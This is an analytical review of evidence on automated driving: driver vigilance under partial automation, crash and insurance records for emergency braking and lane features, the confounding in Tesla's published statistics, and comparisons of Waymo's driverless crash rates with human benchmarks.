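The experiments support most steps of a mechanism that Bainbridge described for industrial plants. When a car drives well for hours and the driver finds nothing wrong at each check, checking starts to look unnecessary. In *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, and most did nothing when it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they didn't ask about trust, and doing nothing is sensible when the car is already steering away.

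As drivers come to trust the automation, they become less vigilant. Some pick up a phone. Others watch the road while their minds wander, which *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes as common when driving is monotonous. Drivers also lose the feel of steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers were less stable after taking over from a car that had been steering for them.

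When the car fails, the driver has to notice the hazard, realize that the car won't respond, and act. The failures on the Volvo track came at the second step. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people act when events depart from what they expect, so a driver who expects the car to brake will let an obstacle get closer before reacting, because its approach looks normal at first.

Improving the automation can leave the whole car no safer. Suppose that in every 100,000 miles a car meets 100 situations that will end in a crash unless the driver steps in, and the driver misses 2 per cent of them, causing two crashes. Engineers then improve the car so that it meets only ten such situations. If the driver now misses 20 per cent of them, there are still two crashes.

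| | Situations per 100,000 miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Better car, equally alert driver | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Better car, less alert driver | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Better car, nobody watching | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The improved car is safer overall only if the number of failures falls by a larger factor than the share drivers miss goes up. If drivers missed 2 per cent of failures at first, that share could rise at most fiftyfold, to 100 per cent, so a car that failed a hundred times less often would be safer even with a sleeping driver. The danger is greatest at intermediate reliability, when drivers trust the car but still have to catch its failures.

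It is unknown how steeply misses rise with reliability in real cars, because neither Volvo's track tests nor the IIHS trials deliberately varied the car's reliability. Victor and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 18 studies, mostly from aviation and process control, in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering from failures. The analysis supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it is on the road.

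### When supervision works

Most of the Volvo drivers, 55 of 76, avoided the obstacle. Reminders improved attention. Eleven of the 30 drivers without reminders looked away for more than eight seconds at some point, while none of the first 16 drivers with them did. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a track experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which requiring drivers to hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders made them more successful at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane without warning.

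Practice and training can help too. In the pooled studies, people took back control a full second faster the second time. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise predictable failures. In those cases, they changed where they looked and took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of failure. The 16 manual-only drivers in Victor's study had experienced a lane drift 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared, and five still hit the bag. Professional training doesn't always prevent lapses either, as Uber's safety driver showed in the fatal Arizona crash.

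Some automation gives drivers more time to react. Reagan and colleagues cite field research in which people using adaptive cruise control kept longer gaps and braked more gently than when driving unaided. Partial automation might also make drivers more attentive, as InsideEVs argued in its report on an IIHS test of the idea. IIHS strapped a large pink teddy bear to the back of an SUV that repeatedly passed drivers in a Mercedes. But the experiment tested whether drivers noticed the bear, and the Volvo drivers who crashed did so even though they had seen the obstacle.

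Less fatigue is another plausible benefit, and Volvo's manual presents Pilot Assist as a way to relax on long trips. A half-hour experiment can't measure relief that builds up over a day's driving, but it can detect sleepiness. Within that half hour, three of the 30 Volvo drivers without reminders reported extreme sleepiness, as did two of the 76 with reminders.

Only five of the 129 pooled studies used a real car. People in a simulator may take more risks because a crash has no consequences, or pay more attention because someone is watching. Zhang and colleagues found that a more realistic simulator did not significantly change takeover times, but times in real cars may still differ. Liang and colleagues analyzed 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure. The people in those cars were probably test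 drivers who expected failures, so simulators probably don't explain the whole gap.

None of the experiments described here included the remote staff who help robotaxis. Their job differs from a Level 2 driver's because the car has often already stopped when they start work, so they have more than three seconds to respond. Like the driver, though, they have to understand a scene they haven't been watching.

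The filmed trials avoid the artificial setting but cover too little distance to observe serious crashes. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39 million kilometres driven. That distance is more than a thousand times what the two IIHS trials analysed combined, so researchers there counted behaviours such as glances, nudges of the steering wheel and eating instead.

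## Crash and insurance records of driver assistance

Police and insurers record millions of crashes, far more than any filmed trial could observe. Researchers can use these records to compare cars that have a driver-assistance feature with similar cars that lack it. The comparison measures the feature's overall effect in real driving, including any effect on the driver. The evidence is strong for automatic emergency braking and much weaker for partial automation.

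### How emergency braking halves rear-end crashes

The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. Nine carmakers listed the features fitted to 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts matched those cars with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed.

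Police reports don't include mileage, so PARTS estimated how much each group of cars drives by counting how often those cars were hit from behind. This count can serve as a measure of exposure to traffic because a car's own automatic emergency braking does little to prevent these crashes. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

The counts for dry roads in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which draws on the same data, illustrate the calculation. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 37 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them, compared with 89 times for cars without it. The crude reduction is 1 − (37 ÷ 89), or about 58 per cent.

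That figure is too high because cars with emergency braking are newer on average, and newer cars crash less often for other reasons too. After adjusting for model year, driver age, alcohol, weather and other factors, PARTS estimated a 49 per cent reduction in the 2025 study.

The method would overstate the benefit if emergency braking made cars stop so sharply that more drivers ran into them from behind, because the extra rear impacts would look like extra driving. But according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a separate analysis using each vehicle's actual mileage gave a reduction of 50 per cent, against 48 per cent from the crash-based method, so any such bias must be small.

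Earlier work reached a similar figure. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Do Automated Vehicle Crash Avoidance Technologies Keep Us Safe?* (2019) summarised results from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS that studies insurance claims. Collision warning alone was associated with 27 per cent fewer rear-end crashes, and warning plus automatic braking with 50 per cent fewer.

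PARTS also measured how the benefit changes with the severity of the crash. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% (48–50) | 55% (54–57) | 42% (36–47) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking: hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (4–13) | 8% (2–13) | 10% (2–18) |
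| Lane departure warning and lane keeping: running off the road | 5% (3–7) | 9% (5–13) | Not significant |
| The same plus lane centring: running off the road | 4% (1–7) | 11% (5–16) | 12% (1–21) |

For pedestrian braking, the "all crashes" column covers only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police rarely record the others.

Emergency braking helps least in the worst rear-end crashes. PARTS suggests that many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. The data included too few deaths to estimate an effect on fatal crashes alone. The method also can't separate crashes that emergency braking prevented from those it made milder.

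The systems have improved, reducing rear-end crashes by about 46 per cent in 2015–2017 models and 52 per cent in 2021–2023 models. But the benefit varies with conditions. The next table repeats the crude calculation for several kinds of road, using PARTS's 2026 counts. Its percentages are higher than the adjusted ones, so the differences between rows matter more than the percentages themselves.

| Condition | Striking cars that had emergency braking | Struck cars that had it | Crude reduction |
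|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Dark, no street lights | 21.0% | 34.1% | 49% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |

PARTS cautions that its 2026 study did not measure effectiveness directly and that snowy states may have a different mix of cars. But a different mix should affect striking and struck cars about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Sensors may work less well in snow, and a car on ice needs much more distance to stop even if its software brakes at the right moment.

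The adjusted benefit also falls with the driver's age, from 52 per cent for drivers under 25 to 35 per cent for those aged 75 or over. PARTS speculates that older drivers more often meet situations the system cannot handle, such as another car cutting in.

### Pedestrians and darkness

The evidence on pedestrian braking is less settled. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), cars with pedestrian braking had 27 per cent fewer such crashes than the same models without it, and 30 per cent fewer with injuries. The 27 per cent reduction is more than three times the 8.5 per cent that PARTS found, and well outside the PARTS confidence interval.

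Neither organisation explains the gap. PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians, and some systems may detect these other groups less well. The adjustment for newer cars probably matters more. In the 2026 study, 25.2 per cent of the cars that injured someone on foot or on a bicycle had pedestrian braking, compared with 32.2 per cent of the cars in the comparison group. Before adjustment, this gives a reduction of 29 per cent, almost the same as the IIHS figure. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much of the reduction is due to the braking system and how much to other improvements in newer cars.

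The two sources also differ on darkness. For about 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. Pedestrian braking cut the odds of a crash by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent under street lights, but made no difference at night on unlit roads, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

PARTS found no significant effect of lighting in either study. Its 2026 data include 804 crashes on dark, unlit roads, where the crude reduction is 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in daylight. PARTS's data run to model year 2023, three years later than the newest cars IIHS examined, and night-time performance has improved in tests. WTOP's *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer* (2025) reports that cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60 per cent of the motoring organisation AAA's night-time track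 tests in 2025, up from 0 per cent in 2019. But AAA tested only four cars in 2025, at 25 mph.

Crash records also provide a rough check on Li and colleagues' finding that detectors miss children more often than adults. If pedestrian braking often failed for children, cars with it would make up a larger share of the cars that hit children than of those that hit adults. In PARTS's data, 20.6 per cent of the cars that hit children aged four to nine had pedestrian braking, compared with 24.0 per cent of those that hit adults aged 20 to 64. These figures show no sign of a failure with children, but the younger group had only 233 crashes and the difference could be chance. The share was higher for teenagers aged 15 to 19, at 29.3 per cent, and PARTS could not explain why.

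### What insurance claims add

Police never hear about many minor crashes, but insurers do when someone files a claim. HLDI usually compares claim frequency, the number of claims for each year that a car is insured. Property damage liability is the most relevant type of cover for damage that a driver causes to other people's property.

HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years. Mazda sold its features in bundles, so HLDI compared bundles. IIHS's release *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that forward emergency braking with a collision warning was associated with 13 per cent fewer property damage claims. The figure was 39 per cent for the fullest bundle, which added pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention, automatic high beams, a driver fatigue alert and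 automatic braking in reverse.

The 13 per cent is consistent with PARTS's 49 per cent, because property damage claims include scrapes in car parks and many other crashes that forward braking cannot prevent. Braking in reverse added a large benefit because it can prevent some of those crashes. The fatigue alert added no benefit, but it works only at certain speeds and on clearly marked roads, so HLDI may have had too few cases in which it mattered.

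### Partial automation and the Nissan puzzle

Carmakers nearly always sell partial automation in cars that also have emergency braking. To find out what the automation adds, researchers have to compare these cars with cars that have only the crash-avoidance features.

HLDI made that comparison in 2021 for the Nissan Rogue and for BMW and Mini cars, and IIHS (2024) summarises the results. Rogues with a collision warning and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer property damage claims than Rogues without them, and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. An earlier HLDI bulletin had reported early evidence that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but the 2021 study did not confirm this. BMWs with emergency braking and a warning had 13 per cent fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. Adding lane centring made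 no further significant difference.

Even the gain from BMW's adaptive cruise control is doubtful, because the cars that had it also had a better emergency brake, which combined radar with a camera and worked at higher speeds on some models.

The claims data don't include the type of road, so the many claims for car-park scrapes could hide a benefit on motorways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for one using police reports from 17 states and estimated mileage for the same Nissan and BMW models. It covered only rear-end and lane departure crashes, the types that partial automation could plausibly prevent. It compared motorways, where drivers use the system most, with roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where they hardly use it.

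The table gives the crash rate of Rogues with partial automation divided by that of Rogues with only the matching crash-avoidance features.

| Nissan Rogue | Motorways | Roads limited to 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure crashes | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

Cars with partial automation had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where ProPILOT Assist cannot centre the car in its lane unless it is following another vehicle.

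Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of those years had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a better package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. The difference in lane departure crashes on motorways was also greatest in the dark, as one would expect if headlights were the cause.

Cicchino's mileage data did not separate road types, so the comparison with slow roads is not decisive. If owners with partial automation do more of their driving on motorways than other owners, the analysis makes the system look worse on motorways than it is, and better on slow roads.

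For BMWs, the rate ratio for lane departure crashes on motorways was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.17. This range is consistent with anything from about a third fewer crashes to a sixth more. Nobody knew whether the system was on during any of the Nissan or BMW crashes, and both systems are early designs.

In newer evidence from PARTS, lane centring brought no extra reduction in run-off-road crashes overall. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, only cars with lane centring had a significant reduction, but that estimate has a very wide interval.

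Partial automation can also prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino calculated that rear-end and unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate highways made up 6 per cent of police-reported American crashes in 2021. A perfect system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent about 3 per cent of police-reported crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

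### A feature that changes nothing but looks safer

Some companies publish crash rates with a feature on and with it off. Comparing these rates avoids the problem of not knowing whether drivers used the feature, but the rates may differ partly because drivers choose where to use it.

Interstate highways accounted for 26 per cent of the miles driven in America in 2021 but 10 per cent of the crashes, so a mile on an interstate was about a third as likely to involve a crash as a mile elsewhere. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, with 0.8 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2.4 on other roads. Its cars have a steering feature that has no effect on crashes, and drivers use it mostly on motorways.

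| | Miles with feature on | Crashes | Miles with feature off | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 20 million | 16 | 5 million | 4 |
| Other roads | 5 million | 12 | 70 million | 168 |
| Total | 25 million | 28 | 75 million | 172 |

On each type of road, the crash rate is the same whether the feature is on or off. Yet overall, the fleet has one crash every 890,000 miles with the feature on and one every 440,000 miles with it off, so the company could truthfully advertise that its cars go twice as far between crashes with it on.

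The same mix of roads can hide an increase in crash risk. If the feature raised the crash rate by 50 per cent on every road, the fleet would have 42 crashes in the 25 million miles driven with it on, or 1.68 per million miles. That is still 27 per cent below the rate with the feature off.

Comparing crashes separately for each type of road solves this problem only if the drivers and conditions on each type are otherwise alike. Cicchino cites research showing that drivers used GM's partial automation system, Super Cruise, less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. Even a comparison limited to motorways would therefore make the system look safer, because drivers used it less on the harder stretches.

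### Tesla's statistics

Tesla has published the average distance between crashes for its cars since 2018, with separate figures for Autopilot, its motorway driving system. In late 2025 it published similar figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives on city streets. Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with the system on, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver, a sevenfold improvement if taken at face value.

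The confounding example applies directly to Autopilot, because drivers use it mainly on motorways. Road type matters less for Full Self-Driving, but comparing either system with the national average has other problems.

- **Vehicle age.** Teslas are newer than the average car, and PARTS had to correct for the lower crash rates of new cars. Teslas also have emergency braking, which many older cars lack, so some of the gap belongs to that feature.
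- **Driver age.** Young drivers crash more often per mile than middle-aged ones, and they are less likely to own an expensive new car. The national average includes them in full.
- **Crash definition.** Tesla's Autopilot reports counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but the national figure beside them covered all police-reported crashes. In PARTS's data, 68 per cent of the vehicles were in crashes with no apparent injury, and many such crashes would not set off an airbag.

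The national average is therefore a poor benchmark for human driving. Teslas driven manually are a better one because they are similar in age and equipment, though they are driven on different types of road. The transport researcher Noah Goodall developed a correction for Tesla's Autopilot figures and, according to Cicchino, concluded that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla's publications suggested.

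Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, applied Goodall's road-type correction to more recent data and reached a result more favourable to Autopilot. They estimated what the crash rate without Autopilot would have been on motorways alone, and Autopilot's rate was still lower throughout the period. In their regression, it was about 21 per cent lower at the start and the gap grew over time, with both results statistically significant. They did not adjust for which drivers used Autopilot or for the conditions in which they chose to use it.

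All four researchers work for Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Their review concludes that every crash study of partial automation with a statistically significant result points to lower risk, which seems to contradict IIHS. Both rely partly on the same HLDI studies but disagree about what to compare. Lennox and colleagues count a reduction when cars with partial automation have fewer claims than cars without any of the technology. IIHS asks whether partial automation reduces claims beyond what emergency braking already achieves. The IIHS comparison is the right one for judging whether a steering system makes cars safer, because buyers can have emergency braking without the steering system.

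Tesla's motorway result does not have that weakness, since all the cars in it had Tesla's standard safety features. It is the strongest published evidence that partial automation may prevent crashes, but it depends on figures that Tesla compiles and outsiders cannot check crash by crash. It also does not cover Full Self-Driving, for which Lennox and colleagues had no data.

Even if Full Self-Driving's crash rate were compared with human driving under the same conditions, it would measure the software and its supervising driver together. If a driver takes over at a difficult junction and avoids a crash, the trip counts as a safe one for the system. The rate can't show how the software would perform alone, so Tesla's driverless service needs its own crash record.

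NHTSA's data cannot settle the dispute either, because the Standing General Order reports include crashes with Full Self-Driving switched on but no mileage. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported in April that NHTSA was escalating its investigation of Full Self-Driving after a series of crashes. An investigation can establish a defect, but it doesn't produce a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

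NHTSA now lists Tesla among the 13 carmakers that have contributed data to PARTS, but Tesla was not among the nine in the 2025 and 2026 studies. PARTS publishes only combined results for several companies and has not had data on whether a feature was on. To judge Full Self-Driving, researchers would need data on Tesla's crashes and miles with the system on and off, broken down by road type, driver age and weather.

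### Acting for the driver and changing the driver's job

Emergency braking is a single component, but the 49 per cent reduction is a result for the whole vehicle, so it already accounts for any extra rear-end crashes by drivers who pay less attention because they trust the brake. The benefit remains because the feature requires no action from the driver and doesn't change the driver's job.

Features that depend more on the driver tend to have smaller effects. Collision warning alone was associated with about half the reduction of collision warning plus automatic braking. In PARTS's study, lane departure warning alone had no significant effect, and lane keeping, which steers, had a small one, possibly in part because many drivers switch it off. Cicchino notes that only about half of drivers keep such systems on even when the car remembers the setting, whereas the Rogue's system had to be turned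 on for every trip.

Partial automation changes the driver's job from driving to supervising. Experiments with drivers gave good reasons to expect more crashes from that change, but Lennox and colleagues are right that the crash records don't show an increase. Adaptive cruise control keeps steadier gaps between cars, which may offset the harm from distraction. Drivers may also use the systems too little, and on roads that are too safe, for either the benefit or the harm to appear in the records. Of the owners of GM cars with Super Cruise, 28 per cent never used it, and the one study that compared the system's crashes with its use had only eight relevant crashes.

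## Crash records of driverless fleets

Unlike the figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driverless fleet's crash record doesn't depend on how well a driver supervises, though remote staff still affect it. In the United States, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is the main comparison by researchers outside the company. The researchers started with reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies often filed several updates on one crash, and General Motors and Cruise each reported the same Cruise crashes, so the 1,692 reports covered only 977 incidents. The researchers removed 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't crashes, such as a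 parking gate arm hitting a car. They also removed two with incomplete accounts, which left 736 crashes.

The three researchers read the company's account of each of the 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 borderline and 577 too minor, and counted the borderline ones as reportable, which makes the automated cars look less safe. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

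For the human benchmark, the researchers used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, excluding those on interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

| | Crash involvements | Miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
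| Human drivers | 900,509 | 222 billion | 4.06 |

The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

This result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted as reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 per million miles, about 80 per cent above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that were clearly reportable gives 0.5, or 88 per cent below it. But people also leave many crashes unreported, 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes according to NHTSA estimates that Waymo cites. Adding the unreported crashes raises the human rate to about 8.6, so Waymo's rate would be slightly lower even with all 372 crashes counted.

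The researchers checked their judgments against notes of police involvement, which appeared in 68 per cent of the reportable crashes, 42 per cent of the borderline ones and 16 per cent of the minor ones. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. However, 16 per cent of the 577 minor crashes is about 92, and police were involved in about 180 crashes in total, more than the 159 they counted. This doesn't prove an undercount, because police may attend a minor crash because one of the cars has no driver. If Waymo's crashes were increased in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64 per cent below the human one.

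### Cities and types of crash

The human rate in the table below is an average over each urban area. The last column gives a rough 95 per cent range for the ratio, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes alone.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.16–0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.42–0.96 |
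| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.11–0.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0.13–3.7 |

The Austin result shows very little because the crash counts are so small. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The Phoenix result may make Waymo look somewhat safer than it is. Arizona requires drivers to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human crash rate there probably includes more minor crashes.

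San Francisco accounts for a third of Waymo's miles but only an eighth of the human-driven miles, so the pooled human rate mostly reflects the other cities. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives a reduction of 67 per cent, almost the same as the published figure.

The type of crash matters more than the city.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
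| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle running into it from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side or angle impact | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Any crash with a known injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice. They would have done so about 22 times at the rate of human drivers.

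The cyclist result is inconclusive. Waymo had three cyclist crashes in 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 2.5. The uncertainty interval runs from 62 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Companies had to report any contact with a cyclist, however slight. In its later and larger dataset, Waymo counts nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts.

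### Two human benchmarks for San Francisco

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case "unknown" until it gets the report, so the count of three could rise.

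The Waymo and IIHS reductions for all injury crashes are nearly identical, at 82 and 81 per cent. But the human crash rates used to calculate them differ widely, especially in San Francisco.

| | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Same, Waymo | Reduction, IIHS | Reduction, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
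| All cities | 1.49 | 3.77 | 81% | 82% |

Waymo corrects for crashes that people don't report. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is 1.47 times the reported number (1 ÷ 0.68). This correction accounts for the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco it raises the IIHS figure only from 1.27 to 1.87, which still leaves a 3.6-fold difference.

Most of that factor probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the federal definition of the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo uses crash and mileage data for the counties it serves and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. Those are usually dense districts, where people crash more often per mile. For San Francisco, Waymo's area better matches where its cars drove, so the IIHS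 figure of 35 per cent fewer crashes there probably understates the difference.

The overall reductions agree because Waymo counts more crashes for both its own cars and human drivers. For its own cars, Waymo includes any crash in which someone alleged an injury, which gives 0.67 crashes per million miles. The IIHS researchers included only those they thought a person would report, which gives 0.28. Waymo's rate is about 2.4 times the IIHS rate for automated cars and about 2.5 times for human drivers, so the ratio between cars and drivers barely changes. The close match is partly luck, since the results for individual cities differ by 10 to 14 percentage points, some higher and some lower.

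Airbag deployments are a useful check because counting them requires neither a correction for unreported crashes nor a judgment about police reporting. Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is 84 per cent in San Francisco and 77 per cent in Phoenix. Without the correction to the injury benchmark, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

Both analyses use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so they are not fully independent. If Waymo's fleet were no safer than human drivers, the company would have had to overstate its miles threefold or leave out two-thirds of its reportable crashes to produce the IIHS result. Teoh and Kidd also wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's safety researchers and others. The checklist asks researchers to reconcile the different reporting rules for people and companies, which both analyses try to do.

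It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet goes 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than human drivers, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

### Insurance claims

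Liability claims provide a measure of safety that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against its cars with claims against human drivers from the same areas. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims (summarised in Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). That was 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the gap.

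A 92 per cent reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims. The driverless cars had only two, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 per cent. Liability claims are also a narrower measure than crash involvement, because people mostly claim against the party they hold responsible. A car that other drivers often hit from behind would have few claims against it.

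### Comparing crashes without mileage

Two studies use only crash data, so they do not need mileage. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 accidents involving automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 accidents involving human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary in the study of crash types, automated vehicles were less likely than human-driven ones to have an accident in most of the matched situations, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent while turning.

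Those two figures point to possible weaknesses but don't establish them. If automated vehicles drove more of their miles at dawn and dusk than people did, they would have more accidents then despite driving just as well. The data also combine fully automated vehicles with cars that a person was supervising.

Jang's November 2026 study compares the mix of crash types. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' accounts into the categories that NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with that sample. Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of automated-vehicle crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was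 0.19 to 0.56.

The turning result seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding, but they included all turns and supervised cars, so the two findings are not directly comparable. Jang's finding on turns is also the weaker of the two, because there is no way to confirm from the federal data how well the model identified those crashes. The single-vehicle finding fits the 85 per cent reduction per mile that Teoh and colleagues measured.

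Neither result shows whether automated cars crash less, because a crash type's share of the total can fall when other types become more common. Jang's estimate for rear-end crashes is more informative. For every 100 times that another vehicle hit an automated one from behind, an automated vehicle hit another from behind about 12 times. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Jang also found problems in the companies' reports. The language model recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other party, because it tended to follow the company's account. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end estimate. Tows are also a misleading measure of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159, probably because companies collect any car that can't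 continue by itself. Treating every tow as a sign of a severe crash made reversing crashes look ten times as common as among human drivers.

### Cummings's objections and Waymo's replies

Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, reached a much less favourable result in her study of crashes in California between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports her rates as follows.

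| | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Average human driver, non-interstate roads | 224 |
| Waymo | about 1,000 |
| Rideshare drivers | nearly 1,400 |
| Cruise | up to 3,000 |
| Zoox | up to 4,000 |

Cummings said that Waymo was at best as safe as rideshare drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. But she did not consider the rates scientifically valid, and she went on to study the causes of the crashes.

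Differences in counting explain most of the gap between her Waymo figure and the IIHS result. One is that companies report minor contacts. Teoh and colleagues judged only 17 per cent of Waymo's driverless crashes reportable, or about 170 in 1,000.

The human figure of 224 also appears to count crashes, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles in crashes. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so 224 crashes become about 400 crashed vehicles. After both corrections, Waymo's rate is about 58 per cent below the human one. Using the IIHS rates for 2023 gives 57 per cent.

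Cummings's findings on causes don't depend on these rates. In nearly half the crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. She attributes many of these to "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. She also found cases where an automated car detected a vehicle reversing out of a driveway but neither slowed nor sounded its horn.

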